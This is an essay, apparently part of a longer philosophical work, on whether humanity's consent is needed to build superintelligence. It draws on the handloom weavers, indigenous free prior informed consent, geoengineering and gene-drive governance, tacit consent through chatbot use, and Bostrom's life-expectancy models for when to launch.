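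It is also hard to say whose permission the mill owners would have needed. In a statement reproduced in *The Industrial Revolution*, an economic history, Yorkshire linen weavers complained that ruined cotton weavers had crowded into their trade, which had few power looms, and that manufacturers had used the surplus of workers to cut pay. Earlier, the spinning machines that made the weavers prosperous had put women who spun at home out of work all over England. A veto for each trade would protect whoever gained from the last invention against the next one, but if the spinners had had one, the weavers would never have had their good years.

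The weavers' strongest complaint was political. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. Weavers petitioned Parliament for help but got little. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, and the authorities broke up the meeting by force, in what is now known as the Peterloo Massacre. A Parliament that weavers had helped to elect might also have allowed the power loom, but the weavers would have had some say in the decision and its terms.

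### The argument from precedent

Defenders of AI often point out that nobody asked humanity's permission for farming, printing or the industrial revolution. Some make the separate claim that a whole society cannot consent to anything. The historical precedents alone do little to show that permission wasn't needed, since slavery also went on for thousands of years without the consent of the enslaved. A better version of the argument is that hardly anyone now wishes somebody had stopped farming or factories. If people had a right to be asked about such changes, the inventors violated it, and the world is better off because they did. It seems simpler to say that there was no such right.

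But people can be glad of an act that infringed someone's rights. The sick man who took a drug from a stranger's stockpile did nothing wrong overall, but he still owed the owner something. People alive today are also poor judges of whether the industrial revolution was worth it, since they got the benefits while others suffered the harms. Acemoglu and Johnson think prosperity became widely shared only after about 1850, when a weaver who was 30 in 1806 would have been 74.

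The precedents also vary more than the argument implies. Farming spread over thousands of years, and nobody could have asked permission for its effects because nobody knew what they would be. Governments did control printing, and for long periods before 1695 English printers needed a licence for most books. Railway companies had to get an Act of Parliament for each line, mainly because they wanted the power to make landowners sell, and the landowners could argue their case before construction began. Parliament did hear from the weavers, in an inquiry that reported in 1835, but by then power looms were making 71% of the cloth.

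In *The Principles of Political Economy*, Mill argued that new machines seldom harm workers as a class, because owners introduce them gradually and pay for them out of growing wealth. Printing put copyists out of work, for example, but compositors and pressmen soon outnumbered them. He thought legislators would have a duty to slow machines down if they ever came fast enough to cut seriously into the money available for wages. AI companies expect their machines to come fast, so his reassurance does not apply to them.

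### Keeping what people already have

G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. Cohen was a Marxist and did not mean conservatism in party politics. He thought people can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its relation to them, and not just for how much value it contains. He also thought people have to accept some things as given, and he called an attitude of mastery over everything "repugnant, and, at the limit, insane" (quoted in Quigley 2024, *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*).

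Someone who agrees with Cohen could accept that AI will write better songs and teach better lessons than people, and still want people to keep doing both. The weavers had something similar to lose. They worked at home with their families and set their own hours, while factory workers kept the owner's hours under close supervision, so a factory job at a weaver's old wage would not have replaced what the weavers lost.

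Philosophers have found gaps in Cohen's argument. Samuel Scheffler points out that a painter may care about particular paintings and still destroy one to make another, so caring about particular things doesn't by itself favour those that already exist. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) notes that people who want to maximise value can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting a thing's history as part of its value. Quigley instead starts from psychology, arguing that people grow attached to the things that make up their lives, that breaking these attachments hurts, and that some contentment with what one has is part of a good life. On this account, the reason to keep a thing fades gradually once it has gone, which would explain why hardly anyone now wants to bring back handloom weaving, though the weavers had good reason to want to keep it.

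Cohen declined to say how much weight his bias should have relative to other values. Harry (2007) replies in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, that weighing values against each other is part of a philosopher's job. The omission is a serious problem for anyone who wants to apply Cohen's principle to AI, because few people would keep data entry going for its own sake, and the principle alone doesn't determine which kinds of work are worth keeping.

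Cohen's principle also gives a reason to preserve things rather than a right to be asked, since a wise planner could follow it without consulting anybody. Quigley's version gives more support for asking, because a planner cannot tell from outside what people are attached to or how strongly. But it supports asking only as a way of finding this out, so the planner could still overrule them.

### Losing the power to bargain

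In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he had changed his mind and wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work, nobody would need workers. Acemoglu and Johnson think that what he saw of the cotton industry probably persuaded him. They argue that for workers to gain from new machines, the economy has to create new tasks for people or hire more of them elsewhere, and workers need enough power to claim a share of the gains.

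AI that did nearly all work could remove both. Employers and governments listen to ordinary people partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight. If that need disappeared, a strike would put no pressure on anyone. A government could replace every lost wage with a payment, but people would still depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the payments. This loss differs from the ones Mill had in mind, because a candidate who fails to get one job can apply for another, while people who lose their bargaining power also lose a means of contesting later decisions. Anyone seeking their consent would therefore have to ask before they lost that power, while a refusal could still affect the outcome.

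But votes may be able to do what strikes did. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to offend them. The weavers had neither the vote nor the right to bargain, so we can't tell from their history what happens to people who keep the vote but can no longer bargain. And a vote helps only those who can cast it where the decisions are made, which for AI is mainly in the United States and China.

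### The rights of peoples

The two human rights covenants of 1966 begin with the same article, which gives all peoples a right of self-determination by which they "freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development". The United States has ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, and China the one on economic, social and cultural rights, so the article binds both countries.

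The right to self-determination belongs to a people as a whole, and a government normally exercises it for them. If Congress lets companies build AI, Americans have arguably exercised theirs. The right is more useful to countries that have no part in that decision, though banning AI at home may not help them much. Call centres in the Philippines employ more than a million people, many of them serving American companies, and no Philippine law could save those jobs if the companies switched to AI. Still, the companies were always free to take their business elsewhere. Self-determination doesn't entitle a country to keep its customers, just as Mill thought competitors had no right to keep theirs.

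International law has a rule for asking a whole community before changing its way of life. In 2007 the UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples by 144 votes to 4. It is not a treaty, but the four states that voted against it (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) have since endorsed it. Its central standard is free, prior and informed consent. "Free" and "informed" mean much the same as they do in medical consent. The information must cover what the project is, how long it will last and how it is likely to affect the people. "Prior" means that the state asks before it approves a project and leaves enough time for a decision. The consent is collective, because the people decide through their own institutions.

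Whether indigenous peoples' right to be consulted amounts to a veto depends on the project. Under the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, states may not relocate them, or store hazardous materials on their land, without their consent. For mines, dams and other projects on their land, and for laws that may affect them, states must consult them in good faith "in order to obtain" consent. A 1994 draft would have let indigenous peoples require consent before any project on their land, but governments would not accept it. James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on indigenous rights, concluded in 2009 that the declaration gives no general veto but creates a strong presumption against going ahead without consent where the effects on a people's life or land would be direct and significant.

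Courts have applied the idea unevenly. In 2007 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that Suriname needed the consent of the Saramaka, descendants of people who had escaped slavery, for any large project with a major impact on their territory. In Canada, where the constitution imposes a duty to consult, a court cancelled the approval of the Trans Mountain oil pipeline in 2018 because the government had consulted First Nations badly. The government consulted them again and reapproved the pipeline. In 2020 the court upheld the new approval and said that the duty to consult did not include a veto.

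The nearest thing to a real veto came in India, under a national law on forest rights. In 2013 the Supreme Court asked twelve village councils to consider how a planned bauxite mine in the Niyamgiri hills would affect local people's religious and other rights. All twelve opposed the mine, and the government refused permission for it the next year.

These cases suggest that a duty to ask can exist even when nobody is physically threatened. The villagers could object to losing a sacred hill, even if the mine injured nobody. But the standard was written for small communities with their own institutions and a long history of losing land to more powerful neighbours. A state that wanted to build a data centre on indigenous land would have to seek the people's consent for the building, but not for the AI that a company trained inside it.

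### Whether AI is different

People who think AI calls for more consent than earlier inventions usually say that nobody can avoid or undo it, that it will reach everyone, and that its makers foresee and intend its effects. Each of these features has some precedent.

Nobody could avoid the car either, since even people who never drive live in cities built for traffic. If people cannot avoid a technology, their use of it is not evidence that they agreed to it, so a company cannot cite its millions of users as proof of consent.

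Farming became irreversible once there were more people than hunting and gathering could feed. Other technologies have been easier to abandon. Every country has now stopped selling leaded petrol for cars, and Britain could have returned to handlooms in 1820, when 240,000 people still knew how to use them. AI that did most work for a generation would be harder to give up, since few people would still have the skills to take over. This is a reason to ask people before the change, but it applies only if they do stop working.

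Nuclear tests in the atmosphere spread fallout around the world, and greenhouse gases affect every country. In both cases governments negotiated treaties only after the damage had begun. The industrial revolution also reached most of the world, but it took more than a century, and in the meantime people could see its effects elsewhere or emigrate to places that had fared better. If AI changes every country within a decade or two, people won't be able to do either.

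The most important difference is that the makers of AI can foresee the change they are working towards. Edmund Cartwright, who patented the first power loom in the 1780s, meant to mechanise weaving, not to replace most human labour. Decades later, even the economist David Ricardo misjudged the effects of machinery. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, describes the company's goal as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Governments already treat planned changes differently from unplanned ones. Since 1970, US federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, and they normally invite the public to comment. No such rule could have applied to the adoption of farming, because nobody planned it.

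Foreseeing a loss isn't enough to create a duty to ask, since the new baker may also know that the old bakery will close. But the old baker can find other work, vote for a different council or open a shop somewhere else. If AI companies succeed at what they say they are trying to do, many people will be unable to find other work, and voting or opening a shop may become much less effective for them. That supports a claim to take part in a collective decision before the change, much as the weavers demanded a Parliament that represented them, but not a veto for each person whose job is at risk.

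## Whether all of humanity can consent

A claim to take part in a decision about AI is worth little unless eight billion people have some way to make that decision together. The medical model of consent, in which each person says yes or no for themselves, soon fails when one decision covers everyone.

### One refusal stops everything

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that a patient who refuses treatment can overrule any number of physicians. This causes little trouble, because other patients can still have the treatment. But when a project affects everyone, one person cannot opt out while it goes ahead for the others. Hansson posed the resulting dilemma in 2006. Either one refusal stops the project for everybody, or the procedure "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" (a phrase Häggström quotes) and is not informed consent.

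If only one person in a million would refuse to let anyone build superintelligence, about 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people would refuse, and one refusal is enough to prevent unanimity. If people decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^8,000,000,000, or about e^−8,000, a decimal point followed by more than 3,400 zeros. Unanimity is unlikely in much smaller groups too. If one person in a hundred would refuse, a group of 69 has only an even chance of agreeing. People influence each other, so their decisions aren't independent, but that hardly matters when thousands of them would have to change their minds.

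A universal veto would also reward bluffing. Anyone who was happy to see AI built could still refuse until the builders paid them.

A veto also favours not building, because it keeps things as they are, and nobody consented to that either. A patient hoping for a cure from AI would have no veto over a pause. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) make a similar point in *Earned Consent* about plans to cool the planet. They argue that much of the opposition to these plans rests on consent, and that consent is not absolute. Still, there is some reason to favour refusal where AI might cause extinction, because people can end a pause that turns out to be a mistake.

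Hansson's main objection was that consent responds to a finished proposal, whereas he wanted people to take part earlier, while the alternatives were still open. A yes-or-no question about superintelligence would not capture the view of someone who wants AI that predicts protein shapes but not a machine that outperforms people at everything. He did think informed consent could suit a company's dealings with particular people, such as customers and employees.

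### More say for those with more to lose

The philosopher Jukka Varelius defends collective informed consent against the objection about vetoes. He argues that vetoes are appropriate in some collective decisions, and that in the rest each person's power should depend on how much they have at stake. For example, someone who owns land that means nothing to them should have no veto over its use if other people need it to survive.

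Sweden gives municipalities, rather than individuals, a veto of this kind over hosting a repository for spent nuclear fuel. The council of Östhammar, on the coast north of Stockholm, voted in 2020 to accept one. Residents who disagreed had no veto of their own, though they could move away.

Varelius's proposal works fairly well for the effects of AI on jobs. Unlike ordinary voting, it would give a call-centre worker in Manila more say than someone who would merely get cheaper customer service. It does little to settle the question about death. Everyone has a life to lose, so the weights would be nearly equal, and if any interest is strong enough to justify a veto, it is the interest in staying alive. Varelius allows that desperate circumstances such as wars might make a difference.

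Somebody would also have to decide how much weight each person's stake gets, and whoever did that would largely decide the outcome. AI companies could argue that sick people have the most at stake and want the technology soon, while trade unions could argue that workers who want it stopped have the most at stake.

### Cooling the planet

Häggström thinks the closest comparison to superintelligence in the literature on consent is geoengineering, which means deliberately changing the climate to counteract global warming. The most disputed method is spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight back into space. One country could do this alone, but it might change rainfall on the other side of the world, and nobody could opt out.

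Under the Oxford Principles, a set of guidelines for geoengineering research, researchers should notify and consult the people their work affects, and "ideally" obtain their prior informed consent. Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, doubts that anyone could obtain this consent, because researchers would have to reach billions of people, explain effects that they themselves do not understand, and get agreement from people who are not yet born.

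Wong nevertheless rejects the conclusion that geoengineering must be undemocratic, because explicit consent is only one kind. Consent can also be implied by what people do, or hypothetical, meaning that reasonable people would agree if asked. Without saying who is right, he argues that the kind people insist on depends on the political order they believe in. Those who want citizens to take part directly in decisions will demand explicit consent, while those content to elect representatives may accept less.

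Wong is correct that the failure of one kind of consent does not prove that all kinds fail. But, as he notes of implied consent, experts can infer the weaker kinds without asking anyone, so people who want to go ahead can also claim that everyone has agreed.

Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer, in *Political Legitimacy in Decisions about Experiments in Solar Radiation Management*, looked for a standard that somebody could meet. In 2009 they had proposed rules for climate experiments based on those for medical research. One rule required researchers to first secure the consent of the global public, perhaps through national representatives. They later saw a flaw in the comparison with medicine. Two people considering an antidepressant trial can decide separately, and if one joins, the other faces no risk, whereas nobody can take part in a large climate experiment unless everybody does.

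They concluded that requiring everyone's consent would make such experiments impossible, and that what matters in collective decisions is legitimacy, meaning that the body making the decision has the right to make it. For this they borrowed a test that Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane had devised for international institutions:

- Democratic states consent to the institution and continue to do so. Morrow and colleagues would also want the consent of the larger undemocratic states, since so many people live in them.
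- The institution does not persistently violate human rights, keeps to its stated mission and methods, and does more good than any feasible alternative.
- Outsiders can find out what it is doing, challenge its goals and methods, and penalise it if it fails.

Morrow and colleagues consider the last condition the most important. They would call a committee of benevolent experts illegitimate if the public had no effective way to monitor and sanction it, even if the UN General Assembly had voted unanimously to give the committee control of the climate.

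This test requires much less than unanimity, but no AI company passes it, because no group of states has authorised any company to take risks with the rest of the world, and people outside the United States have almost no means of penalising one. Its proponents mean it only for experiments, and say that deployment might require stricter conditions because the consequences are more serious and last longer. Releasing a superintelligence seems closer to deployment than to an experiment. If a trial of sulphate particles went badly, governments could stop spraying and most of the particles would fall out of the stratosphere within a couple of years, but nobody knows whether people could withdraw a superintelligence.

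The American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, has asked for less than everyone's consent. Legal Planet's *An ethical framework for climate intervention research* (2024) quotes its advice that funders should require an independent body to approve any research with significant risks before it begins, with closer scrutiny of larger or riskier projects. Such a body could stop a reckless experiment, but the people at risk would not have chosen its members, so its approval would not count as their consent.

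### Majorities and governments

Groups too large for unanimity usually vote. Majorities expose people to the risk of death, for example when a parliament goes to war or raises a speed limit, so the claim that no vote could authorize a deadly risk is too strong.

People who lose a vote have reason to accept the result partly because they can campaign to reverse it, wait for the next election, or win on some other issue. A vote to build superintelligence might not leave them these options. If superintelligence led to extinction, or to a world in which machines made the important decisions, neither the losing side nor members of the majority who changed their minds would get another chance to decide.

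A supermajority rule reduces this problem by making approval harder, but it doesn't remove it. If two thirds of the world's adults voted to go ahead, nearly 2 billion adults would still be exposed to the danger against their will. It is also hard to say why the threshold should be two thirds rather than 90%. Like a veto, a supermajority rule favours leaving things as they are, which is easier to defend when the alternative is irreversible.

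Nobody has the means to hold a world referendum, so in practice governments would have to decide for their citizens. Each country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, and there are so many small countries that a two-thirds majority could represent as little as 8% of the world's population. India and China together have more than a third of the world's people but only two of the 193 votes. Weighting votes by population instead would let a few large countries outvote all the rest.

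Buchanan and Keohane worry about the distance between citizens and the officials who finally act for them. Voters choose a legislature, which supports a government, which appoints diplomats, who set up an international body, which hires staff. Those staff may have little reason to care what the voters want. In many countries, citizens don't choose the legislature in the first place.

Governments have still managed to act together on some dangers. Morrow and colleagues discuss the nuclear test-ban treaties, the first of which banned tests in the atmosphere in 1963. The governments that signed gave up a dangerous activity of their own, whereas the builders of superintelligence would need permission to endanger everybody else. A small group of governments can plausibly promise restraint without consulting the whole world, because restraint exposes fewer people to new dangers.

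### Whether using a chatbot counts as agreement

Tacit consent, which people give through their conduct, would not require a vote. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, according to Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*, and Google and Meta each reported about as many for their own assistants. These people signed up voluntarily, so perhaps they have tacitly accepted what the companies are doing.

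In a Vox essay, senior reporter Sigal Samuel (2024) rejects this argument for three reasons. Many users do not know the technology's downsides, such as the electricity use that led Google and Microsoft to retreat from their climate pledges. Many feel they have little choice, just as Samuel stays on the social network X only because journalists are expected to be there. Even if using a chatbot counts as consent to that chatbot, it is not consent to the larger project of building AGI.

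The first two reasons prove less than Samuel needs. Hardly anyone knows how a phone company treats its suppliers, but people who buy its phones have still agreed to buy them. Most people would rather not have to work for a living, but their employment contracts are still valid. If such ordinary ignorance and economic pressure always invalidated consent, people could validly consent to very little.

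The third is much better. Someone who pays for help with a spreadsheet has not agreed to everything the company may do with the money, any more than a bank's customers have agreed to its investments. The customer also cannot waive the rights of people who took no part in the transaction. If nobody used more than one of the three companies' assistants, their users would make up a little over a third of humanity. Anyone who counts use as consent should presumably count non-use as refusal, which would put a majority against the companies. That would be unfair to them, because many non-users have no internet connection, but no more unfair than counting every user as a supporter.

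Silence or conduct can amount to consent under the right conditions. If the chair of a committee proposes moving next week's meeting to Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none, the members have agreed, because they knew what their silence would mean, objecting was easy, and an objection would have made a difference. Using an AI product is not consent to superintelligence in this sense, because no AI company has told its users that it counts as consent, and users who cancel their accounts are in as much danger as before.

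Philosophers had much the same argument about governments. John Locke held in 1689 that anyone who so much as travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its laws. David Hume answered in 1748 that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep does not freely accept the captain's authority by staying, since he would drown if he left. A country's residents can sometimes emigrate, but nobody can leave the world in which the companies release their models.

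A subtler version, which Wong calls implied consent, infers what people would accept from how they behave in similar situations. On this view, people who drive accept some chance of dying for convenience, so they must accept an equal chance of dying from another technology that is just as useful. Wong objects that this requires an objective measure of risk, and that people's values may differ between parts of their lives and change over time. The inference fails for AI because nobody knows the size of the risk and there is no similar technology to compare it with. Driving is also a poor comparison because drivers choose how much to drive.

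### Children and people who do not exist yet

More than 2 billion people are under 18. The younger ones cannot give informed consent, so even if every adult agreed, humanity as a whole would not have consented.

Parents may consent to a dangerous operation that their child needs, but they may not volunteer a healthy child for a dangerous experiment that offers the child nothing, however much it might help others. By that standard, the parents of a child with an incurable disease could perhaps accept a serious risk from AI on the child's behalf. The parents of a healthy child would have a weaker case, because the child has a long life to lose and could benefit from safer AI later. Many parents would refuse, so the veto problem would remain, with parents exercising the veto for their children.

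People who are not yet born cannot be asked for their consent. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues that appeals to their actual or presumed consent are confused and give no reason to restrict genetic changes that future generations would inherit. This argument seems right, though limited. Nobody can violate a requirement to get consent from someone who does not exist, and if such a requirement did apply, it would forbid having children.

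People may not do whatever they like to those who come later, even though future people cannot give or refuse consent. If a company buries poison in containers that will leak in 200 years, it wrongs the people who will drink the water then. It wrongs them by exposing them to poison, and their lack of consent has little to do with it. Future people are owed some protection of their interests, and someone alive today would have to speak for them. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, who can advise public bodies and review their decisions but cannot block them. Such an office may be sensible, but the commissioner cannot consent on behalf of people who are not yet born.

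### A panel of one hundred

Some people, including Matthew Barnett, conclude that collective consent is an empty idea. Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In his Effective Altruism Forum post *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he proposed that people consider giving AI agents legal rights, such as the right to own property, so that the agents would have less reason to deceive them. A commenter objected that the present course of AI development could strip humans of power without their agreement. The commenter added that a substantial risk of this could be acceptable if people broadly consented to it in exchange for the benefits, but doubted that they had.

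Barnett replied that consent makes sense for individuals in particular circumstances but is much less coherent for a society. He cited agriculture and the industrial revolution as precedents, and thought collective consent to such changes was neither meaningful nor achievable. He preferred to compare harms and benefits, and believed that for people alive today the benefits of faster progress significantly outweigh the danger of a violent loss of power.

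His critic then suggested a test in which 100 randomly chosen literate English speakers would spend several months reading and questioning experts. Afterward, they would say how much risk is worth taking for faster AI, and whether speeding it up is good at all. The critic asked whether Barnett would change his mind if they strongly disagreed with him.

He said he probably would not. He cared about what people want for themselves, and people think about their own lives differently from the large questions of fact and policy that the panel would consider. He also said a few months would be too short, since governments trust people with doctorates to design vaccine policy rather than people who have spent a few months reading about vaccines online. He guessed that the panel would mostly defer to expert opinion and let AI continue at roughly its current pace, perhaps slightly slower and with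 more regulation, while a sizeable minority would insist on staying ahead of China.

Barnett is right that the panel could not consent for anyone else, because the world's 8 billion people never appointed its 100 members to waive their rights. Leaving out everyone who doesn't speak English makes this worse, though the critic did so only for simplicity. The philosopher Arnon Keren argues more generally against treating what an informed public would decide as if the public had decided it. He says such a result may be evidence about the right policy but has no authority of its own. The panel's result would not be very precise evidence either. If 60 of the 100 favoured slowing down, the true figure in the population they were drawn from could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

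But Barnett claims that AI is worth the risk to people alive today, and they know something about what they are willing to risk. The comparison with vaccines supports him less than he suggests, because experts work out how well a vaccine protects and how often it causes harm, but in most countries an adult who has heard their findings may still decline the injection. If Barnett will not let an informed panel count against his estimate, he needs to say what would. His critic suspected that he was relying on his own best guess at the preferences people reveal by their behaviour, which is close to the implied consent that Wong criticises.

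The panel would be more useful as a check on people who claim to know what everyone wants. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes a much larger version, in which the leading AI models would consult their users around the world and draft a kind of global constitution for AI. According to the essay, the result would have limited legitimacy because the users might not be representative, but the constitutional traditions people now respect began with exclusions at least as serious. That is true, and a reason to try. But those traditions gained much of their legitimacy later, as excluded people won the vote and amended what others had written without them, and a constitution for AI would need to leave time for the same process.

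### A balloon, a mosquito and two babies

Scientists and governments have tried to apply weaker forms of consent to three other technologies that could affect people far beyond their users.

In 2021 a team from Harvard planned to fly a balloon from Kiruna, in northern Sweden. The first flight would only test equipment. A later one would release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust in the stratosphere to see how it behaved. The Saami Council, which represents organisations of the region's indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups wrote to the project's advisory committee. They objected that the organisers had not spoken to the Saami or to the Swedish government, and that the technology was too dangerous to pursue. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, called off the flight, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

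The flight itself threatened nobody. Morrow and colleagues would not have required global consent for it, because they exempt even the release of a few tons of particles from an aeroplane. The Saami Council was objecting to where the research might lead. That objection is reasonable if, as some critics of geoengineering argue, research builds momentum that makes later use more likely. But the council spoke for a people of perhaps 100,000, and its refusal also affected everyone who might one day want the technology, including people in hotter and poorer countries who had not been asked either. The refusal worked only because the organisers and their hosts cared about it. In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking anyone. The Mexican government found out afterwards and announced a ban.

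Gene drives raise this problem in practice. A gene drive is a genetic change that an animal passes on to nearly all of its offspring instead of half, so a few released mosquitoes could in principle spread it through a whole species, across national borders. Some researchers hope to use gene drives to suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children. In 2018 the countries that belong to the UN biodiversity convention rejected calls for a moratorium. They agreed instead that governments should consider a release only after a risk assessment and, "where appropriate", only if the indigenous peoples and local communities it might affect have been asked for, or have given, their free, prior and informed consent.

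The phrase "sought or obtained" is broad, since a government that asks for consent and is refused has still sought it. The decision also gives a special role to communities near the release, although the drive might spread across a continent. And it leaves open what happens when a community and its government disagree. In August 2025 the military government of Burkina Faso shut down Target Malaria, a project that had been releasing genetically modified mosquitoes without gene drives, in preparation for later work. The project had spent years seeking the agreement of villages near its sites. The unelected government that overruled them was also entitled to speak for Burkina Faso at the UN.

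The most demanding standard came from an international summit on human gene editing in Washington in December 2015. Its organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to make changes that children would inherit until the safety problems were solved and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Their parents had signed consent forms, which misleadingly described the work as part of an AIDS vaccine project. There was nothing like a consensus in favour of the work. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

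The summit's organisers had not said how many people make a consensus, in which society, or who would declare that one existed. In a 2017 report, the US National Academies asked instead for continuing public participation, which is easier to provide because it requires no particular outcome. The consensus standard was vaguer but still useful in a clear case. It had clearly not been met in 2018, and by 2020 about 75 countries prohibited the practice. It would help much less in a closer case, where supporters could cite a favourable poll and opponents could point to the people who still objected.

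A public statement organised in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, sets a similar condition for AI. Its signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is "strong public buy-in". As with gene editing, clearly nobody has met this condition yet. If AI companies one day claim that they have, no existing institution has the authority to confirm it.

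## Whether an expected benefit to everyone can replace consent

If humanity cannot consent to superintelligence, its builders might argue that they don't need consent, because everyone stands to gain. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that the gain could be worth a very large risk. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares developing it to a bypass operation for severe heart disease rather than to Russian roulette. Without surgery, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, which adds up to near-certain death within months. Surgery carries a much larger risk of immediate death but offers many healthy years if it succeeds.

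Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, human extinction is terrible because it would kill eight billion people, but the absence of later generations adds nothing to the loss. The choice is surprising because, as Häggström points out, Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the far future.

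### The 97% threshold

The simplest model in the paper compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Call the average number of years people have left without it *L₀* and the number they could expect if it went well *L₁*. Let *p* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. People can expect *L₀* years if nobody launches and (1 − *p*) × *L₁* years if somebody does, so launching raises life expectancy when

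*p* < 1 − *L₀*/*L₁*.

Bostrom sets *L₀* at 40 years, because global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. For *L₁* he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant risk, people would live another 1,400 years on average. The threshold is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. A 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people already have left.

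The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The model also assumes that everyone would get the treatment. If only one person in a hundred got it, and nobody knew in advance who, the average would be about 54 years and the threshold about 25%. The paper does not address how countries would share the benefits.

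### Waiting for a better surgeon

A patient can also postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. In the second model, the risk of catastrophe starts at *p₀* and falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances, while people go on dying of other causes. The best time to launch is when waiting another year would reduce the risk by no more than a person's chance of dying in that year. The table applies the formula in the paper's appendix.

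| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% | Risk at launch after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |

If safety research is very fast, the risk soon becomes small and there is no need to wait long. If it is very slow, people gain little by waiting, so the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, even at a 50% risk of killing everyone.

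This model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which gives an average of 40 remaining years but implies about 200 million deaths a year. The real figure is 62 million, because most people alive are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15% and falls by a tenth each year. Launching at once is optimal in the model, but waiting another year would cut the risk by 1.5 percentage points, while less than 1% of people would die in the meantime. The error shrinks over longer waits, as the people now alive grow older.

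Bostrom then assumes that some people care less about a year of life the further off it is. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the paper's formulas make the 40 years worth about 18 and the 1,400 worth about 33, so the threshold for launching now instead of never falls from 97% to 44%. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the threshold rises to 72%.

The best launch date varies just as much. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, immediate launch is best in the model without discounting. With 3% discounting, it is best to wait 29 years, but if the quality of later life also doubles, immediate launch is best again. Safety research cannot determine which of these answers is right, because they differ only in how much people value the distant future and a better life.

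People may also value their thousandth extra year less than their first. Few would bet their life on a coin toss to double their remaining years. Bostrom borrows a measure of this reluctance from health economics, which implies that a person would need about a 60% chance of winning to take the bet. Using this measure lowers the simple threshold only from 97% to about 93%. But nobody has had to choose between an ordinary life and one of 1,400 years, so applying the measure to that choice is a guess.

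In the most elaborate models, safety research can speed up once developers have built a system but not yet released it, because they can then study the system itself. Bostrom expects very fast progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for perhaps a year, and diminishing returns after that. In many of these models, the best policy is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one version, developers test the system repeatedly and use the results to decide when to release it. He adds that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on them.

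### What Bostrom does not claim

The paper says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Replying to online criticism, Bostrom added that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, and that it might be part of a more plausible view. He also thought it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" based on the simple model, which shows only that launching raises life expectancy when the risk is below 97%, if the model's assumptions hold.

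Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls such disclaimers a deniability clause. He accuses Bostrom of preparing to make a bold claim and retreat to a modest one when challenged, and thinks Bostrom should answer for publishing this analysis first and leaving future generations for later. Bostrom conceded to another critic that people would probably quote his paper this way. The criticism is partly fair, since Bostrom states in the abstract, without qualification, that developing superintelligence "is not like playing Russian roulette". But the paper's subtitle limits it to existing people, and philosophers often work out what a view implies without holding it.

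One reader raised a serious objection to the view itself. Any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to gamble the human race on a small chance of living for centuries, and if it had lost, nobody alive today would have been born. Most people also care at least a little about what happens after their death. If people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, they would be justified in waiting about 22 years instead of 9. The risk at launch would then be 16% instead of 32%.

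### The patient has not agreed

The comparison with surgery makes the lack of consent more obvious, because a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, however good the odds. One reader complained that Bostrom's analysis ignores the patient's preferences and leaves the decision to a planner who maximises welfare. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that analysing the trade-offs is useful regardless of who should decide.

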